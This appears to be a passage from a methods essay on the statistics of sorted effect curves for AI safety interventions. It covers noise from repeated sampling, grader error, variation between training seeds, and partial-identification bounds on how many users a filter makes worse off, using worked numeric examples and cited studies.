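A developer can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, hundreds of times if necessary. This *paired design* works because a language model can start every conversation afresh. In a clinical trial, by contrast, each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so researchers never learn how the same person would have done on the other. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people can't completely forget their previous thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment. For the same reasons, a developer can't pair users this way.

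A developer who runs the same prompt many times with and without the intervention can estimate the effect on that prompt, whereas a sorted effect curve normally uses an average over similar prompts. If a prompt gets 60 harmful responses in 200 runs without the intervention and 20 in 200 with it, its harm reduction is about 0.20. The developer can calculate this without a regression or a list of characteristics. With enough runs, the developer would find the 100 prompts on which Intervention B increased harm, even without having recorded that they describe delusions.

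Pairing also makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. Two versions of a model tend to fail on the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt removes much of the random variation that comes from which prompts were chosen. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalyzed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired one. Averaging several responses per prompt increases precision further. For a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated that a difference between two models had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

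It is therefore tempting to drop the regression altogether, subtract the two harm rates for each prompt, and sort the results.

### Sorting the raw differences

Suppose every prompt has a 20% risk of harm both with and without the intervention, so the intervention does nothing. The developer samples ten responses per prompt from each version. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 18 points. The sorted curve runs from about −29 points at the 5th percentile to +29 at the 95th. About 39% of the prompts appear to get worse, and the tenth that appears least helped has an average estimated effect of −31 points.

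More responses per prompt shrink this false spread, but slowly:

| Responses per prompt from each version | Standard deviation, in points | 5th to 95th percentile, in points | Responses needed for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9 | −29 to +29 | 20,000 |
| 40 | 8.9 | −15 to +15 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 5.7 | −9 to +9 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −3 to +3 | 2,000,000 |

Adding more prompts only makes the developer more certain of the wrong curve. With 1,000 prompts and 100 responses each, resampling the prompts gives a 95% interval of roughly −10.0 to −8.6 points at the 5th percentile, where the true effect is zero.

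Psychologists have the same problem when they ask whether everyone shows an effect. In the Stroop task, people name the color of a word's ink, and they are slower when the word spells a different color. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* calculates how much noise to expect in such tasks. Reaction times vary by about 200 milliseconds from trial to trial, so with 100 trials per condition, each person's measured effect has a standard error of 28 milliseconds. The average effect is only about 50 milliseconds, so even if everyone's true effect were exactly that size, about 4% of people would seem to have a reversed effect.

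The noise also varies by prompt. It depends on p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's risk, so it is largest when the risk is near 50% and tiny when responses are almost always safe. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the responses are. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got responses with different labels. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. On 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label, while none of the self-harm requests varied that much. If a developer sorted raw differences for prompts like these, copyright requests would probably cluster at both ends of the curve even if the intervention had no effect on them.

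### Separating real variation from noise

With K₀ responses per prompt without the intervention and K₁ with it, the spread of the raw differences has two parts:

variance of observed effects = variance of true effects + average over prompts of [p₀(1 − p₀)/K₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/K₁]

Here p₀ and p₁ are a prompt's true risks without and with the intervention. The developer can estimate the second part from the same data by using the observed rates in place of p₀ and p₁ and dividing by K₀ − 1 and K₁ − 1 instead of K₀ and K₁. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of how much the true effects vary.

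In the example with four groups of prompts, the true effects have a variance of 206 (in squared points) and a standard deviation of 14.4 points. Sampling ten responses from each version adds a noise variance of 199, so the observed variance is about 405 and nearly half of it is noise. With 100 responses from each version, the noise variance falls to 20, or 9% of the total.

Wang calls the first part of the formula data noise, because it determines how much the average changes with the choice of questions, and the second part prediction noise. Both are a nuisance to a developer who only wants the average, but a sorted effect curve is supposed to show the first part. Wang's measurements suggest that this part can be small. For pairs of models on a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. With one answer per question,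 real differences between questions would then make up less than a fifth of the observed variance. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on software tasks, the ratio of standard errors was about one sixth, so real differences would make up roughly 3% of the variance. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness. Safety tests could differ, but a test of an intervention also compares two closely related models, one with the intervention and one without.

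The subtraction matters most when each prompt has few responses. Wang drew five answers per question from the math data and compared the estimated variance with the value from 1,000 answers. Without the subtraction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Shrinkage and deconvolution

Once the developer knows what share of the variance is real, it can move each raw difference toward the average, keeping only that share of its distance from the average. *Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2024), a review of methods in labor economics, describes this *linear shrinkage* as widespread in applied work. In the four-group example with ten responses, the real share is 0.51 and the average effect is 9.6 points. A prompt with an observed effect of −40 points is 49.6 points below the average, so its estimate is 9.6 − 0.51 × 49.6, or about −16 points.

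Shrinkage gives better estimates for individual prompts, but sorting these estimates makes the curve too flat. Their standard deviation is 10.2 points, compared with 14.4 for the true effects and 20.1 for the raw estimates. Shrinking by a factor of the square root of 0.51 would give the right standard deviation, though not necessarily the right shape.

*Deconvolution* estimates the shape of the distribution of true effects by looking for one that would produce the observed distribution after adding the known noise. This is difficult because very different distributions can look alike once noise is added. *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2018) instead calculates the main bias that noise causes at each percentile and subtracts it. This gives valid confidence intervals in large samples as long as the noise also shrinks. Approximations like this need a fairly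 smooth distribution of effects, so a large group of prompts with an effect of exactly zero is a problem here too.

The bias correction that Chernozhukov and colleagues use for their curve is not enough. In the example where the intervention has no effect, redrawing the ten responses for each prompt and applying the correction would only narrow the false range from ±29 points to about ±18.

The most robust remedy is to split the responses and compute GATES, the average effects in ranked groups. The developer ranks the prompts by the raw differences in one half of the responses and measures the effects in the other half, so luck in the ranking can't carry over into the measured effects. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) split responses in a similar way in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.)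 They used half of a model's responses to pick the tenth of prompts that most often broke it, and the other half to measure the failure rate on those prompts. Ranking on only half the responses is less accurate, so the method understates how unequal the effects are.

### A null curve from the same model

A developer can also measure the noise by running the old model twice and treating the second run as the intervention. The true effect is then zero for every prompt, so the sorted differences form a *null curve*. If the intervention's curve is no steeper than the null curve, the data contain no evidence that effects vary.

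The two runs need separate responses, and the new model needs its own null curve because its risks, and therefore its noise, differ from the old model's. In the four-group example with ten responses, the standard deviation of the null differences is 15.7 points for the old model and 12.3 for the new one. The average of the two variances equals the noise variance in the real comparison, 199.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared average scores for self-interested behavior between two runs of the same model version. Across 40 versions of two open models, the scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

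Comparing two runs without the intervention can show surprising changes on individual prompts. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that train on their own answers to math problems, using an untrained copy as the control. In one run of 128 attempts per problem, the copy never solved 25 of 60 competition problems. In a second run, it solved 7 of those 25 once each. Without the control, a researcher could have reported that training had taught the model to solve 28% of the problems it couldn't solve before. Similarly, a prompt that produces no harmful responses before a safety intervention and one afterward may look like a new danger when its risk was just under 1% all along.

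Requiring two successes instead of one lowered the rate of false gains to zero in that comparison, but the rate was 5.8% over all 110 ordered pairs of Xu and colleagues' eleven independent runs of the untrained model. They needed nine runs to estimate this rate reliably to within 2 percentage points. A single null curve is therefore only a rough guide to the false gains that noise can produce.

To find the individual prompts that changed, Xu and colleagues pooled the eleven runs of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and ran an exact test on each problem, with a correction for the number of tests. When they tested each of the eleven runs against the other ten, they found no false changes. A developer could use this test to look for safe prompts that an intervention made dangerous. If a prompt had no harmful responses in a baseline of 128, the test would detect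 a change only if at least seven of 128 responses were harmful after the intervention. If it had none in a baseline of 1,408, two harmful responses out of 128 would be enough.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, does not remove the noise. In the same study, the untrained model's verdict still changed between two runs on 7.5% of 200 math problems, mainly because servers process requests in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time cut the rate of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%.

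### When prompts come in clusters

Xu and colleagues also tested whether self-training made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A first test with 10 prompts showed a 10-point fall in the refusal rate. They then used 50 prompts, with four responses to each from every saved model, and ran the whole test three times on the same models. For one training method, the refusal rate fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points in the three runs. Only the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant.

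Four responses to one prompt resemble each other, so 200 responses carry less information than 200 responses to different prompts would. The *design effect*, which measures this loss, is the true variance of the estimate divided by the variance that a formula for independent responses would give. Here it was between 1.8 and 2.8, so the 200 responses gave about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones. The test could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 11 points. Xu and colleagues concluded that a better test would need several times as many prompts rather than more responses to each.

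A developer making a sorted effect curve therefore needs many responses per prompt to remove the false spread, and many prompts to know how common each effect is.

Different prompts can also be related. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two topics and had a model paraphrase each one six times, then treated the question as the independent unit when computing intervals. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, 1,212 of the prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates, so each shared its request with some prompts and its template with others. Ignoring such links can change conclusions. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of a knowledge test as clusters, the number of neighboring pairs of models on the test's leaderboard that were too close to separate rose from 4 to 6 out of 9.

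For a sorted effect curve, the developer should resample whole clusters of prompts. It should also keep each cluster together when splitting the data, as with prompts from the same user.

### Errors in the grader

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how much a grader's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, which resampling prompts can't reveal. Six models each gave one response to each of 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same responses under 12 differently worded sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing the grading procedure or the grader's assigned role moved that share by up to 20 percentage points.

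The 95% interval for that 24-point range runs from 20 to 29 points, but it accounts only for the choice of requests. The study doesn't show which wording is right, since people also disagree about what counts as harm. The range was 40 points for copyright requests and at most 5.4 for every other category, with zero for harassment.

Does the error cancel when the same grader scores both versions? Kaplan argues that it does if the grader's biases stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. That is only partly right. Suppose the grader flags a share s of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones. Then:

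observed harm reduction = (s − f) × true harm reduction

If a grader's error rates are the same with and without the intervention, its errors can't create an effect where none exists, but they do shrink real effects. Kaplan's grader flagged 77% of a set of harmful medical answers and none of the correct ones, so a true reduction of 10 points would appear as 7.7.

For a sorted effect curve, the bigger danger is a grader whose accuracy differs between kinds of prompts. If s − f is 0.75 in English and 0.45 in a less-resourced language, a true reduction of 20 points in both languages is measured as 15 points in English and 9 in the other. The developer would wrongly conclude that the intervention works less well in the second language, when in fact the grader is less accurate there.

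The error can also differ between the two versions of the model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used automatic grader, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so a paired comparison would count them as harm caused by the fine-tuning.

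*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends correcting the grader with a small sample of human labels. In simulations, tests on a grader's raw scores produced too many false positives, even when the grader agreed closely with people. The basic form of the correction, called *prediction-powered inference*, subtracts the grader's average error on the human-labeled sample from its estimate over all prompts. Suppose the grader finds a harm reduction of 12 points over 1,000 prompts. On a random 100 of them, people also label the responses and find a reduction of 10 points where the grader finds 13. The grader overestimates by 3 points on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 3 = 9 points, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the correction.

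The developer needs human labels for both versions' responses at each end of the curve, and ideally for each language or subject it wants to compare. A single overall correction is not enough, because it moves every percentile by the same amount. The developer should also regrade the same responses with a few other wordings of the grading instructions and publish the resulting curves.

### Differences between training runs

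Repeating a round of fine-tuning with a different random seed produces a slightly different model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken safety. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each of 150 saved versions fulfilled (the harm score). In the most extreme case, models that differed only in their seed scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Randomness in the responses accounts for some of this gap, since scores also varied when the researchers tested one model five times. More passes through the training data (*epochs*) either raised the harm score or left it about the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, however, found that harm usually rose in the first two epochs and then fell, so the choice of when to stop can also change the result.

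Fine-tuning intended to make models safer also produces different results from run to run. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three versions of a safety method. Between seeds, the rate of harmful responses differed by up to 2.3 points and the rate of unnecessary refusals by up to 8. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same defense differed by 8 points in harm before the researchers attacked the model.

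More prompts won't reduce this uncertainty, because one seed can shift the results on many prompts together. In the self-training study, Xu and colleagues compared how many problems a model lost the ability to solve with how many it gained. Resampling the problems for a single run gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for this ratio, but the ratios from three training runs ranged from 0.55 to 1.53.

Chang and colleagues provide better evidence on whether the same prompts stay risky. They trained 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, with 20 responses per prompt. After they corrected for noise, these rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between two models that shared the same *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, but had different seeds in the later safety training. The correlation was 0.811 when the pretraining seeds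 differed.

This is encouraging for a developer that repeats only the fine-tuning, but the effects could still differ at 0.984. If the rates had a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, the gap between two models that differ only in fine-tuning would have a standard deviation of about 5 points on the same prompt, compared with about 18 for models with different pretraining seeds. A curve for one model may therefore be of little use for predicting which prompts the same method would help in the next generation of models.

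### One trained model or a training method?

The right way to resample depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model only needs to know about that model, but a researcher who recommends a fine-tuning method to others needs to know how it works across training runs.

| Source of uncertainty | Claim about one trained model | Claim about a training method |
|---|---|---|
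| Choice of prompts | Resample clusters of prompts | Resample clusters of prompts |
| Random responses | Draw several per prompt and correct for noise | Draw several per prompt and correct for noise |
| Training run | Keep the model fixed | Train several models and resample them |
| Grader | Check against human labels | Check against human labels |

For the second kind of claim, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which resamples training seeds and test examples together. To adapt it to a curve, the researcher would draw training runs and prompts separately, each with replacement, then average each prompt's effect over the drawn runs and sort the averages. Repeating this many times shows how much the curve depends on which runs and prompts were sampled. Nobody appears to have proved that this gives valid bands for sorted effects, and the noise correction is still necessary.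 With three training runs, there are only ten different sets to draw, so the result would be crude, and the researcher should also plot each run's curve separately.

Averaging across training runs before or after sorting can change the curve. Suppose the model from one run reduces harm by 20 points on prompt X and has no effect on prompt Y, while the model from a second run does the reverse. Averaging first gives 10 points for both prompts, so the curve is flat. Sorting each run first and then averaging gives 0 and 20 points. The flat curve shows the method's typical effect on each prompt, but anyone who uses only one of the models will get the unequal effects.

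## Can the curve show how many users are made worse off?

A developer can run one prompt through two versions of a model, but each user lives through a given month only once, with or without an intervention. Suppose the developer randomly gives half of its users a new filter. Over the month, 30% of the users without the filter have a harmful outcome, such as getting dangerous advice from any source, compared with 20% of the users with it. The harm rate may still have risen in some group, such as people who write in a less-resourced language, and a sorted effect curve can show this because it plots average effects among similar users. But the curve can't count the users the filter made worse off, meaning those who had a harmful outcome with the filter and would not have had one without it. There may be such users even if the rate fell in every group.

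*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a drug that saves 80% of one group of patients and kills the other 20%, but saves 60% of a second group and makes no difference to the other 40%. The conditional effect is 60 points in both groups. If half of the unaffected patients would survive anyway and half would die anyway, survival in each group is 20% without the drug and 80% with it, so a trial of any size could not distinguish the two groups.

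### Why the experiment leaves a range

Let q be the percentage of users the filter makes worse off. The rest of the table then follows by subtraction:

| | Harmful outcome with the filter | No harmful outcome with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome without the filter | 20 − q | 10 + q | 30 |
| No harmful outcome without the filter | q | 70 − q | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

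The experiment measures only the totals, because the developer never sees the same user in both situations. No cell can be negative, so q can be anything from 0 to 20. If q is 0, the filter protects 10% of users and hurts nobody. If q is 20, it protects 30% of users and causes every harmful outcome that remains. Harm falls by 10 percentage points in either case. A larger experiment would measure the totals more precisely but still wouldn't determine q.

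If p₀ is the probability of a harmful outcome without the intervention and p₁ the probability with it, the general limits are:

larger of 0 and (p₁ − p₀) ≤ share made worse off ≤ smaller of p₁ and (1 − p₀)

If the harm rate had instead risen from 20% to 30%, at least 10% and at most 30% of users would be worse off because of the filter. When harm is rare, the upper limit is the harm rate with the intervention. If 0.1% of users have a harmful outcome with the filter, it can't have made more than 0.1% worse off, though this could still be 100,000 people in a service with 100 million users.

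In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proved that even unlimited data can't determine the exact share of users made worse off unless, in every group of similar users, the outcome is certain either with the intervention or without it.

### Narrowing the range with user characteristics

A developer that has recorded some characteristics can apply the limits to each group and add up the results. Here is one way to divide the same users:

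| Users | Share of users | Harm without | Harm with | Made worse off, within the group | Made worse off, as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20% | 90% | 60% | 0 to 10% | 0 to 2% |
| Light users, less-resourced language | 20% | 15% | 25% | 10 to 25% | 2 to 5% |
| Light users, other languages | 60% | 15% | 5% | 0 to 5% | 0 to 3% |
| All users | 100% | 30% | 20% | | 2 to 10% |

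The range shrinks from 0–20% to 2–10%. The upper limit falls because only 10% of the heavy users would have avoided harm without the filter, so the filter can't have made more than 10% of them worse off. The lower limit rises because of the light users in a less-resourced language, whose harm rate went up by 10 points.

The lower limit is also the area of the sorted effect curve below zero, here 20% of users times 10 points, or 2%. The upper limit can't be read off the curve because it depends on the harm rates themselves. At least three quarters of the users with a negative conditional effect are not made worse off, while some users in the other groups may be. The curve therefore doesn't show that the filter makes 20% of users worse off, even though 20% have a negative conditional effect.

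The curve can also make the worst effects look too mild. Its lowest tenth has an effect of −10 points. In this example, a formula in Kallus's paper gives a range of −20 to −100 points for the average effect on the tenth of users who are actually affected worst. The average is −20 if the filter makes 2% of all users worse off, since they are a fifth of that tenth, and −100 if it makes 10% worse off, since they are all of it.

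*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) proves that dividing groups more finely never widens the true range. It also shows that four groups are enough to reach the narrowest range the recorded characteristics allow. These groups are defined by whether the intervention raises or lowers the risk, and whether the risks with and without it add up to more than 100%. The upper limit falls only if this sum exceeds 100% in some groups but not in others, so for rare harms, more characteristics can raise the lower limit but not reduce the upper one.

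However, the estimated range tends to be too narrow. In the earlier example, the true effect was zero for the 20 kinds of plain request, but some would look worse by chance and produce a false lower limit of about 0.4% on average. Liang and Wu therefore choose the groups using separate data, and a developer should publish a confidence interval around the limits.

### What the limits have shown in practice

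Economists faced this problem in trials of social programs. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) got plausible distributions of effects for women in a job-training trial only by assuming that those who would do well without the program would also tend to do well with it. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), found that effects differed between people but that the classical limits were "not very informative" about how they differed.

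Fan and Park (2006), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, developed estimates of the limits for outcomes with many possible values. If 15% of users would get more than five harmful responses without an intervention and 25% do with it, at least 10% crossed that cutoff because of the intervention. The lower limit is the largest such increase across all cutoffs. Fan and Park also showed that the standard bootstrap can fail for these limits and used smaller resamples instead.

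Kallus calculated the limits for a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Moving everyone from privately run to publicly run job counseling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months. The data were consistent with nobody losing out until the calculation included personal characteristics. These predicted outcomes only weakly, but they raised the lower limit and its confidence bound above zero, so the change must leave some people without a job they would have found under private counseling. In a large randomized experiment, a poor model of the effects makes Kallus's range too wide but doesn't make it wrong.

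### Assuming that nobody is made worse off

The gap disappears if the intervention never makes anyone worse off, an assumption called *monotonicity*. Then q is 0 and the filter protects exactly 10% of users. A sorted effect curve can disprove this assumption if even one group has a truly negative average effect, but it can't confirm it, because many users could be worse off even when the whole curve is above zero.

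Monotonicity is plausible for the harmfulness of the chatbot's responses, because a filter that only blocks responses can't make them more harmful. It is much less plausible for what happens to the user. For example, someone in distress might ask about self-harm, be refused because of the filter, and turn to a forum where people encourage self-harm. Without the filter, the model would have talked with them and suggested a crisis line. The developer's logs would record only a harmless refusal. To detect the harm, the developer would have to follow up with users, such as by surveying them.

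A filter could also protect the same person by blocking a dangerous answer. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the harm an intervention does directly from the harm it does through an intermediate step, such as driving the user elsewhere. In one of its examples, the direct effect hurts half of the people and the indirect effect hurts the other half, but the two effects cancel and nobody ends up worse off. Knowing about both effects would help a developer that could fix one of them. The method also gives only upper and lower limits on the share of people each effect hurts, and estimating those limits requires assumptions about the intermediate step that random assignment of the filter doesn't guarantee.

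A weaker assumption than monotonicity is that users who would have a harmful outcome without the filter are at least as likely as others to have one with it. This is often reasonable, since some people ask riskier questions whatever the model does. Wu and colleagues show that the upper limit then falls to p₁ × (1 − p₀), which is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, in the example. Applying the assumption within each of the three groups gives a range of 2 to 8%. The range shrinks further if the developer also assumes how strongly the outcomes with and without the filter are correlated. For all users together, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6 gives 3 to 8.5%. The experiment can't test such a claim, and it could be wrong in the cases that matter, where a refusal protects reckless users and hurts vulnerable ones.

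### Should a developer try to minimize this share?

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue against using the number of people made worse off to choose between treatments, because the resulting ranking can be circular. In their hypothetical example, tuberculosis patients can receive no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. This happens because the count ignores how much better or worse each patient does. A developer that used this rule to approve successive updates could likewise end up with a model that is worse for most users than the original.

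The circle can arise only with at least three possible outcomes. If outcomes are only harmful or harmless, the share of users helped minus the share made worse off equals the average harm reduction, which always ranks interventions consistently. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing treatments by their average value to patients, which an experiment can estimate. That seems the better rule for choosing between interventions. The limits on the share made worse off are more useful as a warning, because a lower limit well above zero gives the developer a reason to find out what went wrong.

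The count also includes users who were just unlucky, because a model's responses are partly random. If every user has a 20% risk with or without a filter and the outcomes are independent, 16% of users (0.8 × 0.2) would have a harmful outcome only with the filter, even though it changes nobody's risk. A developer may care more about how many users face a higher *risk*, but the experiment is even less informative about that. In the example with harm rates of 30% and 20%, the share could be anything from zero to just under 90%. It would be close to 90% if just over a tenth of users saw their risk drop from 100% to zero while everyone else's rose slightly.

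### Switching the same user back and forth

To learn about one person's risk, the developer could turn the filter on and off for them in alternate weeks, in random order. This would work only for harms that can recur and do no lasting damage, which rules out the most serious ones. It would also take a long time. Suppose a user's weekly risk is 30% without the filter and 20% with it. After a year, with 26 weeks of each, the standard error of that user's estimated effect is about 12 points, larger than the 10-point effect itself. The developer could still estimate how much the effects vary across users by correcting for noise, as with repeated responses to prompts.

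The more serious problem is *carry-over*, when one week's treatment affects the next week's outcome. If the filter makes the user more careful and the habit lasts, their risk in the next unfiltered week might be 24%, so the filter would seem to lower the risk by 4 points rather than 10. If they instead learn to disguise their requests, the unfiltered risk might rise to 36%, and the filter would seem to lower it by 16 points. Some interventions carry over by design, such as OpenAI's notes about what a user wrote in earlier conversations.

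Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first one can wear off, but users don't forget a trick for getting past a filter the way a drug wears off. Someone who gives up on the chatbot after a refusal also provides no data for later weeks, although they may be one of the people the filter made worse off.

### When one user's filter affects another

Even the range of 0 to 20% assumes *no interference*, meaning that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. If prompts are the units, a single user can violate this assumption by rewriting a blocked request and trying again, since the treatment of the first prompt then changes the second. Treating the user as the unit solves this, because the rewriting becomes part of the filter's effect on that user.

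The experiment's estimate can be wrong if users talk to each other. People with the filter may ask friends without it for the blocked answers. Suppose that, because of this, 20% of filtered users have a harmful outcome, compared with 30% of unfiltered users, and that the rate would be 12% if everyone had the filter. The experiment then shows a harm reduction of 10 points, but filtering everyone would give 18. The experiment can also overstate the reduction, since a trick for getting past the filter may spread faster once everyone needs one. In both cases, the totals in the two-by-two table don't match what would happen if everyone had the filter or if nobody did, so the limits calculated from them can be wrong.

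The developer can reduce this problem by assigning the filter to whole schools, workplaces or countries, so that most people who talk to each other get the same version. But the number of independent units is then closer to the number of schools than to the number of students, which makes both the curve and the limits much less precise.

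## How much of the curve's shape comes from the analyst's choices?

Two analysts can draw very different sorted effect curves for the same intervention, even if both have unlimited data and make no mistakes. They may measure the effect on different scales, give prompts different weights, or disagree about which responses are harmful.

### Points, ratios and odds

Instead of measuring an effect in percentage points, an analyst could compare the *odds* of harm, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose a filter cuts the odds to a quarter of their old value on every prompt. If the baseline risk is 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 (0.20 / 0.80) to 0.0625, which is a risk of 5.9%. The table shows the same filter at three baseline risks:

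| | Baseline risk 1% | Baseline risk 20% | Baseline risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with the filter | 0.25% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Harm reduction, in points | 0.75 | 14 | 30 |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 71% | 60% |
| Odds with the filter ÷ odds without | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The riskiest of these prompts gain the most in percentage points and the least in relative terms, so the two curves would rank the prompts in opposite orders. A curve of odds ratios would be flat. The gain in points rises with baseline risk only up to a risk of 67%, where it reaches 33 points, so it is largest at medium risk, as with the earlier logit without interactions.

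The effect in percentage points is the number of harmful responses the filter prevents per 100 prompts, which a developer needs to know when deciding where to run an expensive filter. The relative reduction is the share of harmful responses that the filter prevents. The odds ratio is more useful for studying how an intervention works, because it can show whether the intervention shifts the model as strongly on safe prompts as on risky ones.

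Which scale gives a flat curve depends on how the intervention works. A filter that catches three quarters of harmful responses on every prompt has a constant relative reduction of 75%, but its odds ratio varies. In medicine, *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) notes that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep the difference, the ratio or the odds ratio constant across populations. Developers know more about how their filters work, but they would still have to check that a filter catches the same share of harmful responses in every language and subject.

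*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from trials of blood-pressure drugs. Treatment cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% in two groups of patients. The risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the group with a baseline risk of 1.5%, and by 8 points in the group with a baseline risk of 20%.

Colnet and colleagues also point out that the average of the groups' reductions in percentage points, weighted by group size, equals the overall reduction. This is generally not true of relative reductions. In the running example with four groups of prompts, the relative reductions are 0% for plain requests (A), 60% for indirect requests (B), 70% for long conversations (C) and −33% for the less-resourced language (D). Their weighted average is 29%, but the intervention prevents 49% of all harmful responses.

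Medical researchers have not settled on one scale. *Absolute vs. relative effects* (Andersen, 2021) reviewed 100 trials with subgroup analyses in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 28 with a yes-or-no main outcome, 17 compared subgroups on a relative scale, nine on an absolute scale and only one on both. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (2010) recommends reporting how both absolute and relative risk reductions vary with baseline risk, partly because a treatment may do a little harm. If an intervention halves the existing risk but adds half a percentage point of new risk to every prompt, a risk of 20% falls to 10.5%, but one of 0.2% triples to 0.6%.

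### When the model decides who gains most

A logit model without interactions predicts the largest gain for people at medium risk, even when that is wrong. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical treatment that halves everybody's risk, so the people at highest risk gain the most percentage points. The model predicts almost no gain for them. Letting the treatment effect vary with baseline risk removes most of this error.

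Philipona and colleagues then simulated trials with 500 to 5,000 people to compare two approaches. *Risk modeling* predicts each person's baseline risk and lets the effect depend only on that prediction. *Effect modeling* lets the effect depend on each characteristic separately. Risk modeling was more accurate in most scenarios because it estimates fewer numbers, but its advantage shrank as the samples grew.

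A developer with a small test set might therefore prefer risk modeling, but it can miss a group whose effect differs from that of other prompts with similar risk. In the running example, the true harm reduction for the less-resourced language is −10 points, but the risk model would estimate about 15, even if the developer knew every baseline risk exactly.

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* reviewed 65 reports on real trials, of which 24 found variation that was both credible and clinically important. In eight reports, the relative effect varied too. High-risk patients gained more in four of these, and patients in the middle gained most in two. In the other two, low-risk patients benefited, but the treatment may have harmed high-risk patients.

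### The least helped are not always the most at risk

A prompt can be at the bottom of the effect curve because the intervention failed or because there was nothing to fix. The *remaining harm*, which is the probability of a harmful response with the intervention, separates the two cases:

| Group | Share of prompts | Harm reduction, in points | Remaining harm | Share of all remaining harmful responses |
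|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain requests | 40% | 0 | 1% | 4% |
| B: indirect requests | 30% | 12 | 8% | 24% |
| C: long conversations | 20% | 35 | 15% | 31% |
| D: less-resourced language | 10% | −10 | 40% | 41% |

Group A gains nothing and is safe, while group C gains the most and still gets harmful responses 15% of the time. If the developer worked on the half of prompts with the lowest effects, four fifths of those prompts would be plain requests that rarely get harmful responses.

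A developer should therefore publish a curve of remaining harm beside the curve of effects. If both curves put the prompts in the same order, each percentile refers to the same prompts on both. The harm curve is also easier to estimate because it needs responses only from the new version.

In studies of people, those who most need an intervention can benefit from it less than others do. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed a two-year experiment, covering more than 53,000 students, in which colleges sent reminders to renew financial aid. In the first year, the reminders raised on-time applications from 37% to 43%. Students with a middling chance of applying without a reminder gained the most, and a rule that favored those least likely to apply did very poorly. The colleges could have kept about 75% of the benefit by sending reminders to a well-chosen half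 of the students.

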